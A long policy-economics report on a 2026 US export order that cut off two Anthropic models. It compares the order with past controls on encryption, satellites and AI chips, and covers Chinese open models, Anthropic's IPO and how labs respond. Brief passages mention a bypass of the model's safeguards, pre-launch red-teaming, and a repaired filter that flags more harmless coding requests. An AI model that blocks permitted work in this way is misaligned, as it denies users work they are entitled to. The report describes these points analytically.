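A government that wants protection from a cut-off can run an open model on its own computers, adapt one to its needs, or train a new one. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen. Both projects adopted Qwen in 2025, before the United States had controlled any model, so the June order can't have been the reason. Adapting a model is cheap, and nobody can take back the downloaded file, but a country that builds on Qwen relies on Alibaba to release the next model.

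Training a frontier model from scratch costs far more. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Anthropic's computing bill for the coming year is roughly three times that. Switzerland's public universities did train a fully open model, Apertus, which they released in September 2025. It has 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, 40 times as many. Parameter count is a poor measure of quality, but the difference gives some idea of the scale on which the leading companies work.

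Even running an existing model takes a lot of hardware. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights fill 2.8 terabytes, the combined memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips. A European government can afford that, but a small hospital would have to rent the model from someone who can. The chips are also American designs, so a country that stops depending on Anthropic may still need US permission to expand its data centre. Chips it has already installed would keep working, which is much better than having an account cut off within hours.

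For most governments, a national model is a backup. It would keep public services running through a cut-off, but only at the level of the best open model, which is about half a year behind the frontier. That may be enough for a tax office, but it would be much less useful to a national cybersecurity agency facing attackers with newer models.

### The American counter-offer

If customers who can't buy American AI will switch to China, the United States can try to keep them by making American AI easier to buy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose full packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications for foreign buyers, and the government can support approved packages with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The program's stated aim is to spread American technology and reduce dependence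 on AI from rival countries.

Cheap finance could help close the price gap with Chinese models, but price was not the problem with Fable in June. The Commerce Department runs both the programme and the export controls that the packages must comply with. A country that bought everything from American suppliers would have more to lose from another letter like the one of 12 June, since its chips, cloud services and models would all depend on decisions in Washington.

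The programme would be more persuasive if the government also made a promise about access. For example, it could promise participating countries several months' notice before withdrawing a model, or continued use of any model they already had. Either promise would limit what officials could do in an emergency, which is probably why a buyer would value it.

### Does China have enough chips?

The usual reply to the substitution argument is that Chinese companies trail at the frontier and lack the chips to serve large foreign demand. The tests do show a lag. The chip argument is strong where Chinese companies host the models themselves, and the November 2026 rule strengthens it by making it harder for them to rent large amounts of computing power abroad.

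It is much weaker for open weights, because the Chinese developer doesn't have to supply the chips. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights and ran them on Nvidia chips rented in the cloud. A German company could do the same, or pay an American cloud provider to do it. Foreign customers could then use a Chinese model without any chips in China, though they would still compete with everyone else for the world's scarce computing power.

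Chip shortages could still hold back the next generation of Chinese models. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts see American labs using plentiful chips to maximize performance, while Chinese firms pursue efficiency and may give up some performance. But there are signs that Chinese developers can do a lot with the chips they have. Trivium China (2026) reports that the delivery company Meituan trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on a cluster of more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai says all its gains came from post-training, in which developers refine a model they have already trained. Beijing also chose to accept part of the shortage when it discouraged its labs from buying Nvidia's H200, after Washington had allowed some sales, to help Chinese chipmakers.

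Money may be a bigger constraint than chips. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, and Anthropic's was about 44 times as much. A company that gives away its weights lets others host the model and keep the income, but it still has to pay for training. Z.ai's market value rose about tenfold between January and July, to $65 billion, so investors can cover its costs for some time. But customers who count on free models of this quality for the next five years are assuming that someone will keep funding them.

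### Will China restrict its models too?

Chinese suppliers have started to hold some models back. Axios reports that Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. By mid-October Epoch classed it as an open-weight model, so the limited release was apparently a temporary head start for defenders, much like Project Glasswing.

The Chinese government has been considering broader restrictions. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks since June 2026, led by the Ministry of Commerce, about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models in China. According to Trivium China (2026), President Xi Jinping signalled in July that China would stay committed to open source, but he also called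 for new laws and risk monitoring, which could mean tighter control over releases.

On 16 October two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of controlled exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26, which companies could export if they followed the rules. The 14 include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that work for the military, core government bodies or critical information networks. Few foreign customers were ever likely to be offered these technologies. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it wasn't aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

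For customers, the exemptions matter more. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) says the draft distinguishes transferring technology from providing access to it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply to installing a restricted model overseas, but not to using one through a website, an app or an API. They also wouldn't apply to technology already public through open-source releases or research papers.

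The line in China's draft is close to the one the United States drew in its AI Diffusion Rule, and nearly the opposite of the one in the June 2026 order, which cut off hosted access. If China adopted the draft as it stands, a company in Brazil that had lost access to Claude could still use a Chinese model over the internet and keep running any open model it had already downloaded.

The next open model is less certain, because an exemption for technology that is already public doesn't obviously cover unreleased weights. AsiaOne reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which still implies that a company might need permission. If so, Beijing could slow or stop a particular release without giving up its general support for open source.

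The list was still a draft at the end of October, but since the day it appeared, companies have had to register some transfers of the listed technologies in advance. This lets Chinese officials see what is leaving the country before they settle the final rules.

How long China keeps releasing open models may depend on how far its labs trail American ones. Trivium China thinks Beijing wants to use the popularity of these models to bring other countries onto Chinese technology while few cheap, open American alternatives exist. That strategy suits a country that is behind, but if a Chinese lab built the world's most capable model, Beijing would have much the same security reasons for withholding it that Washington gave in June. Customers who moved to Chinese models to escape American controls could then be cut off again, keeping only the weights they had already downloaded.

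## What did earlier export controls do to sellers and buyers?

The United States has restricted exports of other products that, like frontier models, cost a lot to develop and had buyers worldwide. The closest comparisons are encryption software, commercial satellites and AI chips. In each case, sellers warned that they would lose their market to foreign competitors because of the rules. The warning was partly right for satellites, is hard to establish for encryption, and has so far been wrong for Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

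### Encryption and the 40-bit limit

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys, so longer keys are harder to guess. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so the government treated encryption as a munition and required the State Department's permission to export it. From 1992 it made an exception for ordinary commercial software with keys of up to 40 bits, or about 1.1 trillion possible keys. Stronger products generally needed case-by-case approval, though banks and American-controlled firms abroad could usually get it.

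The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by an expert committee, found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. The limit was also out of date. In 1995 a French researcher found a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. A few months later an MIT undergraduate did the same with a single $83,000 machine. That machine would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key, but by 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had built one for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 would have gone out of date more slowly, because its threshold rose with the best open model.

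The committee thought the limit had slowed the spread of encryption abroad. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary software. Critics of the rules cited a survey that counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. But when the committee read the brochures for some of the foreign products, it found serious flaws. One British product, for example, accepted a one-character key. The committee did not think comparable American security products were any better on average.

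Major powers, presumably among the most important targets, used encryption they had developed themselves. Few people used encryption even in the United States, where it was legal, so it's unclear how much of the delay in its use abroad was due to the export rules.

Export controls on encryption weakened security for American users too. Software companies made about half their sales abroad, and supporting two versions of a product was expensive, so many sold one version with weak encryption to everyone. Netscape offered Americans a boxed browser with strong encryption, but most downloaded the weaker version because it was more convenient. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows with 40-bit encryption worldwide and expected Americans who wanted stronger encryption to install it themselves.

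Nobody could say how much the companies lost. The affected market might have been worth several hundred million dollars a year counting only dedicated security products, or tens of billions counting everything that might contain encryption. A foreign customer who wanted strong encryption might never invite an American company to bid, so the company wouldn't know it had lost a sale. Some companies would criticise the rules only in confidence, because they feared for their next licence application. AI labs would have similar trouble counting foreign customers who never signed up.

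The National Research Council recommended letting companies export 56-bit encryption products easily and export stronger ones to approved companies that agreed to provide decrypted information in response to lawful requests. It wanted to keep some controls to "buy time" for the security agencies. Within four years the government went further. It moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996 and freed most 56-bit products in 1998. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a technical review. By then online shopping depended on strong encryption, and free programs such as PGP had been circulating abroad for years.

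In 2015, researchers discovered that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the weak export-grade keys, fifteen years after the rule requiring them had ended.

### Who lost the satellite market?

In 1996 the US government moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient one. The same year, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed, and engineers from two American satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, helped review the failure. Members of Congress feared that this help would also improve China's missiles, and Congress put satellites back on the munitions list from 1999.

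The munitions rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), applied to sales to allies as well as to China. They also covered parts, so a French company that built a satellite with an American component needed American permission to sell it.

American companies' share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue then fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014). Satellite Today's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006) reports a drop from 83% to 50%, using figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. The starting points are 20 percentage points apart, so the two sources must define the market differently. Over roughly the same period, the French company Alcatel doubled its share to more than 20%.

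The Bureau of Industry and Security also surveyed companies about their losses. Of the 3,780 organisations that answered, 995 exported under the controls, and about a third of those said they had lost sales because of the rules between 2009 and 2012. They put the total at between $988 million and $2 billion. Most estimated that they had lost less than $2 million each, while two estimated more than $100 million. These figures are the companies' own estimates of business they believed they would have won, and the companies had an interest in looser rules.

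Some of the damage came from fear of the rules rather than from refused licences. One large company turned down a Canadian satellite producer's order for magnets because it found the rules hard to decipher, even though the customer said the magnets were not controlled. Other companies said foreign customers had paid more for parts from elsewhere to avoid American paperwork. The Space Foundation's *ITAR and the U.S. Space Industry*, based on a small survey from 2007, adds that some foreign governments deliberately set bidding deadlines too short for an American company to get a licence. This protected their own industries without a diplomatic row.

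Foreign companies also began to advertise "ITAR-free" satellites with no American parts. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, argues that people have blamed the rules for too much. By 2013 the American share had recovered to 69%, although satellites were still on the munitions list. The earlier fall coincided with the dot-com crash, when several American satellite companies went bankrupt. The first ITAR-free satellite was not launched until April 2005, too late to explain most of the decline. The State Department later found that the best-selling ITAR-free model had contained American parts all along, and its maker had dropped the line by 2013.

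Hoffner also points out that the industry records revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order. This lag only partly helps his case, because the low shares of 2002–05 would include many satellites ordered just after the rules changed, when critics would expect orders to drop. But the 69% share in 2013 came largely from orders placed under the same strict rules, so the rules can't have driven American companies out of the market for good. The rules probably caused part of a temporary decline, and the crash caused much of the rest.

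The American industry could also afford to lose foreign orders. A 2007 government study put lost sales at $2.35 billion over four years. According to Hoffner, this was about 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only about 1% of its total revenue, which implies that foreign sales brought in about 6% of revenue. Anthropic earned about a third of its 2025 revenue abroad, so an equally broad rule would put a much larger share of its revenue at risk.

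China still obtained satellites despite the American rules. The Space Review reports that after 1999 Chinese operators ordered more than six satellites from European and Israeli suppliers and none that were subject to those rules. China also developed its own satellite platform, the DFH-4, and sold it to other countries wary of American controls. The rules may still have kept some American know-how out of Chinese missiles, but market shares and satellite orders would not show this.

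Congress let the president loosen the rules in 2013, and most commercial satellites moved back to the Commerce list in 2014. Companies could then send many items to close allies without a licence, but the ban on sales to China stayed. For the previous fifteen years, American companies had needed licences to sell to allies, and the government had nearly always granted them. In 2007 the State Department processed 8,000 licence applications for arms exports of all kinds to Britain and Australia and approved 99% of them, according to the Space Foundation.

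### Nvidia without China

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, along with the machines for making them. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips that met the new limits. When officials tightened the limits a year later, it designed a weaker one still, the H20. The company's annual reports show what happened to its sales in China, including Hong Kong:

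| Fiscal year ending in January | Revenue from China | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1 billion | $26.9 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | $27.0 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | $130.5 billion | 13% |

Nvidia's Chinese revenue roughly tripled in the two years to January 2025, while the controls were in force. The revenue figures go by billing address and include products other than AI chips. Chinese companies bought weakened chips in large numbers, so the rules affected what Nvidia sold in China much more than what it earned there.

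Nvidia's real loss came in April 2025, when the government began requiring a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and materials it had bought for a market it could no longer supply. It also said it would lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter, or about 15% of what it would otherwise have sold. It later sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, but the chip had been deliberately made less powerful, and few buyers who could get a better one wanted it.

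The US government soon eased its restrictions. In August 2025 it agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25%. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying American chips. Even after the US agreed to license the H20, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025.

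The controls also gave China's chipmakers customers they would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia. China already wanted to replace American chips and had been subsidising the industry long before 2022, but the controls slowed its progress. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. By 2026, though, Meituan had trained a large model entirely on Chinese-made chips, so the delay is shrinking for at least some uses.

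Nvidia itself has thrived. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the company's quarterly revenue had reached $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, with a net income of $65.3 billion. That quarter's revenue was almost seven times what Nvidia had made from sales to China in its best year there. Buyers elsewhere wanted more AI chips than the industry could make, so Nvidia could sell them most of what it would have sold to China. It would presumably have earned even more with access to China, which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called a $50 billion market.

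Nvidia is the best evidence that a seller can lose a large market and still flourish, but the comparison makes AI labs look more resilient than they are. Nvidia spent about 10% of its revenue on research and development in the year to January 2025. Anthropic spent roughly 40% of its revenue on computing for research in the first half of 2026, and it has committed to pay for far more capacity. A lab could therefore become unable to pay for its next model after a loss that would barely affect Nvidia.

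### What happened to ordinary suppliers?

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger group of American companies for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They collected the dates on which the government added Chinese organisations to its export control lists, mainly the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply with certain goods. They then used a database of business relationships to find the American companies that had been selling to those organisations.

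The study compared each affected supplier with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, but whose customers were not on the lists. It covered the three years before and after each listing. This design removes the effects of anything that hit all exporters to China alike, such as the 2018–19 trade war. The two groups had followed similar trends before the listings, which makes it more likely that the controls caused the later differences.

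| Outcome | Change for affected suppliers |
|---|---|
| Share price, first 20 days | −2.5% beyond what market movements would predict |
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by a quarter of its average level |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

The affected suppliers' profit fell about three times as steeply as their revenue, which one would expect of companies with high fixed costs. Banks also lent to them on worse terms.

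The suppliers did not replace the lost customers. Crosignani and colleagues found that the number of customers in the United States, Europe and allied countries in Asia did not increase in the three years after a listing. Suppliers also dropped Chinese customers who were not on any list and took on fewer new ones, perhaps fearing that these companies would pass goods on or be listed next. The Chinese targets adapted better. They found new Chinese suppliers, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed, and their existing suppliers in other countries earned more. The Dutch company ASML, for example, kept selling advanced chipmaking machines to Chinese companies until the Netherlands restricted those exports too.

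The study's best-known figure, a loss of $130 billion in market value, is less reliable than its findings on revenue. The figure is the average loss of $857 million multiplied by the 156 affected suppliers, and it reflects what investors expected in the first few weeks. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a follow-up on mutual funds by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found that the suppliers' share prices later recovered, so investors may have overreacted at first.

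The measure of replacement customers is also incomplete, because it counts relationships rather than dollars. A supplier that doubled its sales to an existing American customer would appear to have replaced none of its lost customers. The fall in revenue suggests that such sales did not make up the loss, at least on average.

Nvidia's success is consistent with these findings. The 8.6% is a gap between affected companies and similar ones, so an affected company could still have grown. The data on company accounts also end in 2022, before the rush for AI chips. Most of the suppliers sold ordinary electronics and machinery, and didn't have other buyers waiting for the products they could no longer sell to China. Frontier labs in late 2026 seem to be somewhere between Nvidia and these suppliers, since computing power is scarce but they still have to compete for customers.

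The finding on capital spending is more encouraging for supporters of controls. Companies cut staff but kept investing, so the average supplier did not start falling behind within three years. But those companies lost less than a tenth of their revenue, and the study doesn't show what a company would do if it lost a third.

### What separates the cases?

| | Encryption | Satellites | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
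| Foreign alternatives | Many, but few built into popular software | Good ones from Europe and Israel | Weaker Chinese chips in limited numbers |
| Ease of copying | Very easy | Hard | Very hard without advanced machines |
| Allied cooperation | Partial, with looser rules | Little | The Netherlands and Japan joined in 2023 |
| Breadth | Almost every foreign buyer | Almost every foreign buyer, and parts | Mainly China |
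| Outcome | Mostly lifted by 2000 | Eased for allies in 2014, China still barred | In force, with some licensed sales |

The three cases suggest that different conditions determine how buyers and sellers fare. Three cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially since the same product often meets or fails several of them together.

Export controls deprive a buyer of a product only if no one else can supply it. China could buy satellites from Europe, so American companies lost orders under the American rules while China suffered little more than inconvenience. But China had no other source for the most advanced chips. Nvidia and its rivals depended on a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, and those factories depended on machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. A handful of governments could therefore block the whole chain, though ASML, the Dutch machine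 maker, got years of extra sales to China because its government acted late.

Once a good encryption program existed, anyone could copy it perfectly for almost nothing, and officials had no realistic way to stop a file from crossing a border. They could only hope that people would not bother to look for it. The export controls worked for a while because strong encryption was inconvenient, but they stopped working when ordinary businesses needed it.

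The harm to sellers depended more on how many countries the controls covered. The encryption and satellite rules applied to friendly countries, where American companies had the most business to lose and the security risk was lowest. Industry campaigned against both sets of rules for years, and the government eventually loosened them for sales to allies. The chip controls left out most rich countries, so Nvidia could grow there while it lost the Chinese market. The government has been able to keep these controls for four years with less damage to the seller, although it has repeatedly changed which chips it allows.

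### Which case does a hosted model resemble?

A file of model weights is much like encryption software, since one leaked copy is enough to defeat an export restriction. Open-weight models are the equivalent of the free encryption programs of the 1990s. The National Research Council thought those programs threatened intelligence gathering less than mainstream products would, because companies were unlikely to rely on software without a reputable supplier. Open models don't have this handicap, since large cloud companies will host and support them.

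A hosted model is more like an AI chip, because customers can't simply copy it and serving it takes scarce hardware. Distillation can partly copy a model, but it takes millions of requests and a training run. Allies matter less than they do for chips, because the leading closed models are nearly all American. But the nearest substitutes are mostly Chinese, and cooperation with Japan or the Netherlands won't keep those off the market.

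None of the three older products could be switched off after the sale. Satellites already in orbit kept working when the rules tightened, and Chinese companies kept the H20s they had installed. Those restrictions stopped only future deliveries, while the order of June 2026 took away a model that people were using that day. This gives a government much more control, but it also gives customers more to fear. Satellite makers redesigned their satellites without American parts to avoid delays and uncertainty about future sales, and a bank that could lose its AI model overnight has a stronger reason to keep an alternative ready.

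Customers of a hosted model can also return more easily. An operator that bought a French satellite in 2003 might not have needed another for fifteen years, but a company that moved its software from Claude to an open model could move it back within days if Claude were clearly better. A short restriction is therefore less likely to make a lab lose its market permanently. The exceptions are customers who have bought chips to run the alternative or built their systems around it, and those whose government has told them not to return, as Beijing did with Nvidia.

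A lab can also reuse its unsold capacity more easily than Nvidia could. Nvidia had to write off chips it had designed for one country, whereas a lab can shift its computing power to other customers or its own research.

Sellers in the earlier cases also tried to keep their markets by offering a weaker version, and AI labs have done the same. Nvidia made the H20 for China and sold better chips to everyone else. Anthropic's public model, Fable, is closer to Netscape's 40-bit browser, because Americans get the same limits as foreigners unless they join an approved list. Fable's safeguards block only certain kinds of work, whereas a weak encryption key left every message exposed. But the safeguards also block some harmless requests from American programmers, who are limited by a restriction aimed at someone else, much as Netscape's American users were.

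## How do labs, investors and staff respond to the threat of restriction?

Companies often react to the threat of a restriction as well as to actual restrictions, as the American suppliers did when they dropped Chinese customers who were not on any list. After the United States cut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, analysts predicted that investors would value AI labs lower, customers would avoid long contracts, and labs would hesitate to release their best models. Enough time has passed to check some of these predictions.

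### One forecaster's before and after

Anthropic was still private in June, so it had no public share price to track. The nearest substitute is *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), in which the forecasting firm FutureSearch redid its published forecasts for Anthropic on 18 June, while both models were offline.

| Forecast | Before the order | During the shutdown |
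|---|---|---|
| Market value 90 days after going public | $1.05 trillion ($750 billion to $1.60 trillion) | $1.09 trillion ($627 billion to $1.84 trillion) |
| Date of the share offering | 20 December 2026 (September 2026 to May 2027) | 15 December 2026 (September 2026 to April 2028) |
| Chance of an offering before 21 May 2027 | About 88% | About 78% |
| Annual revenue rate in May 2027 | $93 billion ($58–145 billion) | $93 billion ($58–149 billion) |

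The first figure in each range is the median. FutureSearch gave a 10% chance that the result would fall below the low end and a 10% chance that it would fall above the high end.

The medians hardly moved because the order hit two models that had been on sale for less than four days, while the older models that earned Anthropic's money stayed available. FutureSearch expected the damage to come through regulatory paperwork. A company going public has to tell investors about an active export order against its main product, the securities regulator would have questions, and one extra round of them could push the offering into 2027. The median valuation rose slightly, which FutureSearch attributed to SpaceX going public at $1.77 trillion.

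After the Commerce Department lifted the order, FutureSearch reran the forecasts. The low end of the valuation forecast rose to about $720 billion, regaining roughly three quarters of what it had lost. FutureSearch didn't expect a full recovery, since investors now knew the government could switch off the company's best product.

These numbers, including the $123 billion loss, are one forecaster's judgements rather than observations. The order may not explain all of the fall in the low end of FutureSearch's range, because the high end rose at the same time, which means the forecaster had become less certain in both directions. FutureSearch's record on the episode is mixed but respectable. Its median date for Fable's return was 22 July, three weeks after the actual date, which fell well within its range. Its revenue forecast now looks too low, because Sacra estimated that Anthropic had already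 reached a rate of $80 billion a year in October.

### What the share sale can tell us

Anthropic's IPO went ahead without the feared delay. The company priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks before FutureSearch's median date. The $83 price was above the planned range of $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). It valued the company at $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in its last private funding round in May, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and the shares rose on their first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic (2026) then announced that the banks running the sale had used their full option to buy extra shares, which brought the total to 1.127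 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion at the offering price.

So the threat of restriction did not stop investors from buying. It is much harder to tell whether they paid less because of it. The people who set the planned price range knew about June, so a price above that range doesn't mean investors ignored the risk.

The price investors paid per dollar of Anthropic's annual revenue does not clearly show a discount for the threat of restriction. In May the company was valued at $965 billion, or about $20.50 per dollar of revenue. Dujmovic's *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* puts its annualized revenue at that time at $47 billion. The November price was about $18.75 per dollar based on Sacra's October revenue estimate, but about $22 based on the company's third-quarter accounts. If the ratio did fall, fear of new controls could explain it, but so could slower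 growth.

Olek Skwarczek of Multiples.vc told Oninvest in June that the order would not matter much if it were reversed, but that permanent oversight from Washington would be a serious risk. Washington reversed the order, but in August it set up a lasting review of new models. Investors still bought the shares. They may have thought the review was mild, or wanted the shares enough to accept it.

### Ninety-four pages of risks

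FutureSearch predicted that Anthropic would still list the export order as a risk after the order ended, and the company did so in its prospectus. Business Standard reports that Anthropic told investors similar actions could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome. According to Zhou, the company also warned that stricter Western rules might let competitors in less regulated regions move faster, and that China might restrict American models in return.

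Anthropic's warning about another order shows only that the company considered one possible and serious enough to mention. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. A company lists such risks partly to protect itself from shareholders who might later say they weren't warned, and it doesn't have to say how likely each one is.

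It is more useful for an investor to estimate what a second order would cost. Dujmovic's *Anthropic Reveals a New Risk for AI Investors* points out that Anthropic had barely begun to earn the revenue directly exposed to the June order. A second order could expose much more, because over 80% of Anthropic's revenue now comes from models at most six months old. If an order switched off all of those models for 18 days and no customer fell back on an older one, Anthropic would lose about $2.7 billion at the third-quarter rate. Most customers probably would fall back, so the real loss would be smaller, but June's was close to nothing.

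A second order might well lead to another full shutdown. Dujmovic thinks a nationality check would take several quarters to build and need the cooperation of every cloud company that resells Claude. This is his own estimate, though he builds software on these systems. An investor might reasonably ask Anthropic how far it has got with building the check.

### Losing access under contract

Axios suggested in June that customers' reluctance to sign contracts could limit revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's accounts show no sign of this, as its revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter. Revenue might have grown faster without the scare, but we can't tell from the total.

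The Pentagon is the clearest public case of a customer spreading its business across AI providers. In June it announced that it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would no longer rely on one provider (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). But the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, so its decision is weak evidence of what an ordinary bank would do. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects the dispute to make some customers delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

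Existing contracts give customers little protection against losing service. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) warned that most agreements with AI providers let the provider suspend service to comply with regulation. It advised firms to find out what remedies they have, prepare a fallback, and expect questions from their own regulators if they depend on a single foreign supplier.

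A customer could ask for more, such as a refund, a discount on an older model, or help moving to a competitor. A guarantee of access wouldn't help, since a government order would override it. Labs have good reason to keep refunds small, because an order like June's would trigger every customer's claim on the same night, whereas most service failures affect only some customers at a time.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the federal government, but not Anthropic, in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, and they lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to cancel the order.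 Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

Legion's claim of harm looks exaggerated. Legion described Fable 5 as integral to its platform, but the model had been out for less than four days and Anthropic's older models remained available. Legion's legal argument was more serious, because it would have required a court to decide whether using a hosted model is an export. The company dropped the suit once the models came back, before any ruling on the merits. Dujmovic dates the dismissal to 3 July.

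Most such cases may end this way. A government that lifts an order within weeks also removes the reason for the lawsuit, so the next company to receive a letter will know no more about its rights than Anthropic did. A court would decide those rights only if a restriction lasted longer or a customer sued for money already lost.

### Why a lab might wait

David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, predicted in Roytburg's article that OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model. Ten days later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, though at the government's request. He also expected Anthropic and the administration to reconcile within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. They reconciled about twelve days later than he predicted. His prediction of another falling-out also seems to have been wrong, since the October prospectus still described new controls as a possibility.

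Simple arithmetic shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a lab can wait *w* days for clearance, or release at once and accept a chance *p* that the government shuts the model down for *D* days. If lost sales are all that matters, waiting is worthwhile only when

p > w ÷ D.

With a 30-day wait and an 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's, *p* would have to be more than 167%, which is impossible. No lab would wait a month just to avoid losing 18 days of sales. If it feared a six-month shutdown, a risk of about 17% would be enough to justify the wait. A lab that waits may therefore fear something worse than a repeat of June, such as a much longer ban, criminal charges or a loss of customers' trust. Or it may have found a way to lose less by waiting, for instance by letting officials test the model while its engineers are still finishing it.

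The government may still restrict a model that it helped test before release. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, for thousands of hours in total. The Commerce Department still restricted the model three days after release. A lab that has seen this will want something closer to written approval, which may be part of why companies take part in the voluntary review when they could legally ignore it.

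### Stricter filters, cheaper models and silence

After June, a lab has more reason to make its filters too strict than too loose, because a wrongly blocked request annoys one customer while a bypass can take the whole model off sale. Anthropic's repaired filter flags more harmless coding requests than the old one, which is consistent with this incentive.

Some safeguards reduce sales even when they block nothing. Anthropic requires business customers who use Fable to let it keep their data for 30 days so it can study jailbreaks, and it admits that this "carries real costs for us with customers". Mowshowitz lists the rule as one reason for Anthropic's weak third quarter. Anthropic adopted the rule before the order, not in response to it, but any lab that responds to the threat of restriction with closer monitoring will face the same objection from banks and law firms.

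A lab can also rely on models that nobody wants to restrict. FutureSearch slightly raised its forecast for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the shutdown because the tool ran on the older Opus and Sonnet models. The drawback is that older models bring in less money per token. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens and Opus $25, so a customer who switches to Opus has to use twice as many tokens to bring in the same revenue. There is little sign that Anthropic, which was already selling the cheaper models, has deliberately pushed customers towards them.

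Keeping the best model for internal use would be the hardest response for outsiders to detect, since a lab doesn't have to announce a model it isn't selling. Labs have a clear incentive to do this. Nolan reports that Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research. According to Mowshowitz, the company also says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to make AI improve itself. But Anthropic has so far continued to sell new versions of Fable to the public and Mythos to approved customers, which is evidence against a general retreat from selling models.

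Labs may also say less about the dangers of their models. Mishcon de Reya found it awkward that Anthropic had described its model as exceptionally dangerous and then argued that the bypass revealed nothing special. The two claims are compatible, because the bypass reached only a small part of what the model could do. But a company that publishes alarming test results gives officials more reason to restrict it than a competitor that publishes nothing does. If labs respond by publishing less, governments will know less about the models they are trying to control.

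### Does clearance favour the giants?

Getting clearance takes staff, secure computers and people who know which officials to contact in Washington. If this cost $5 million a year, it would be less than 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 5% of revenue for a start-up that brings in $100 million a year. The start-up also has fewer other products to sell while it waits for clearance.

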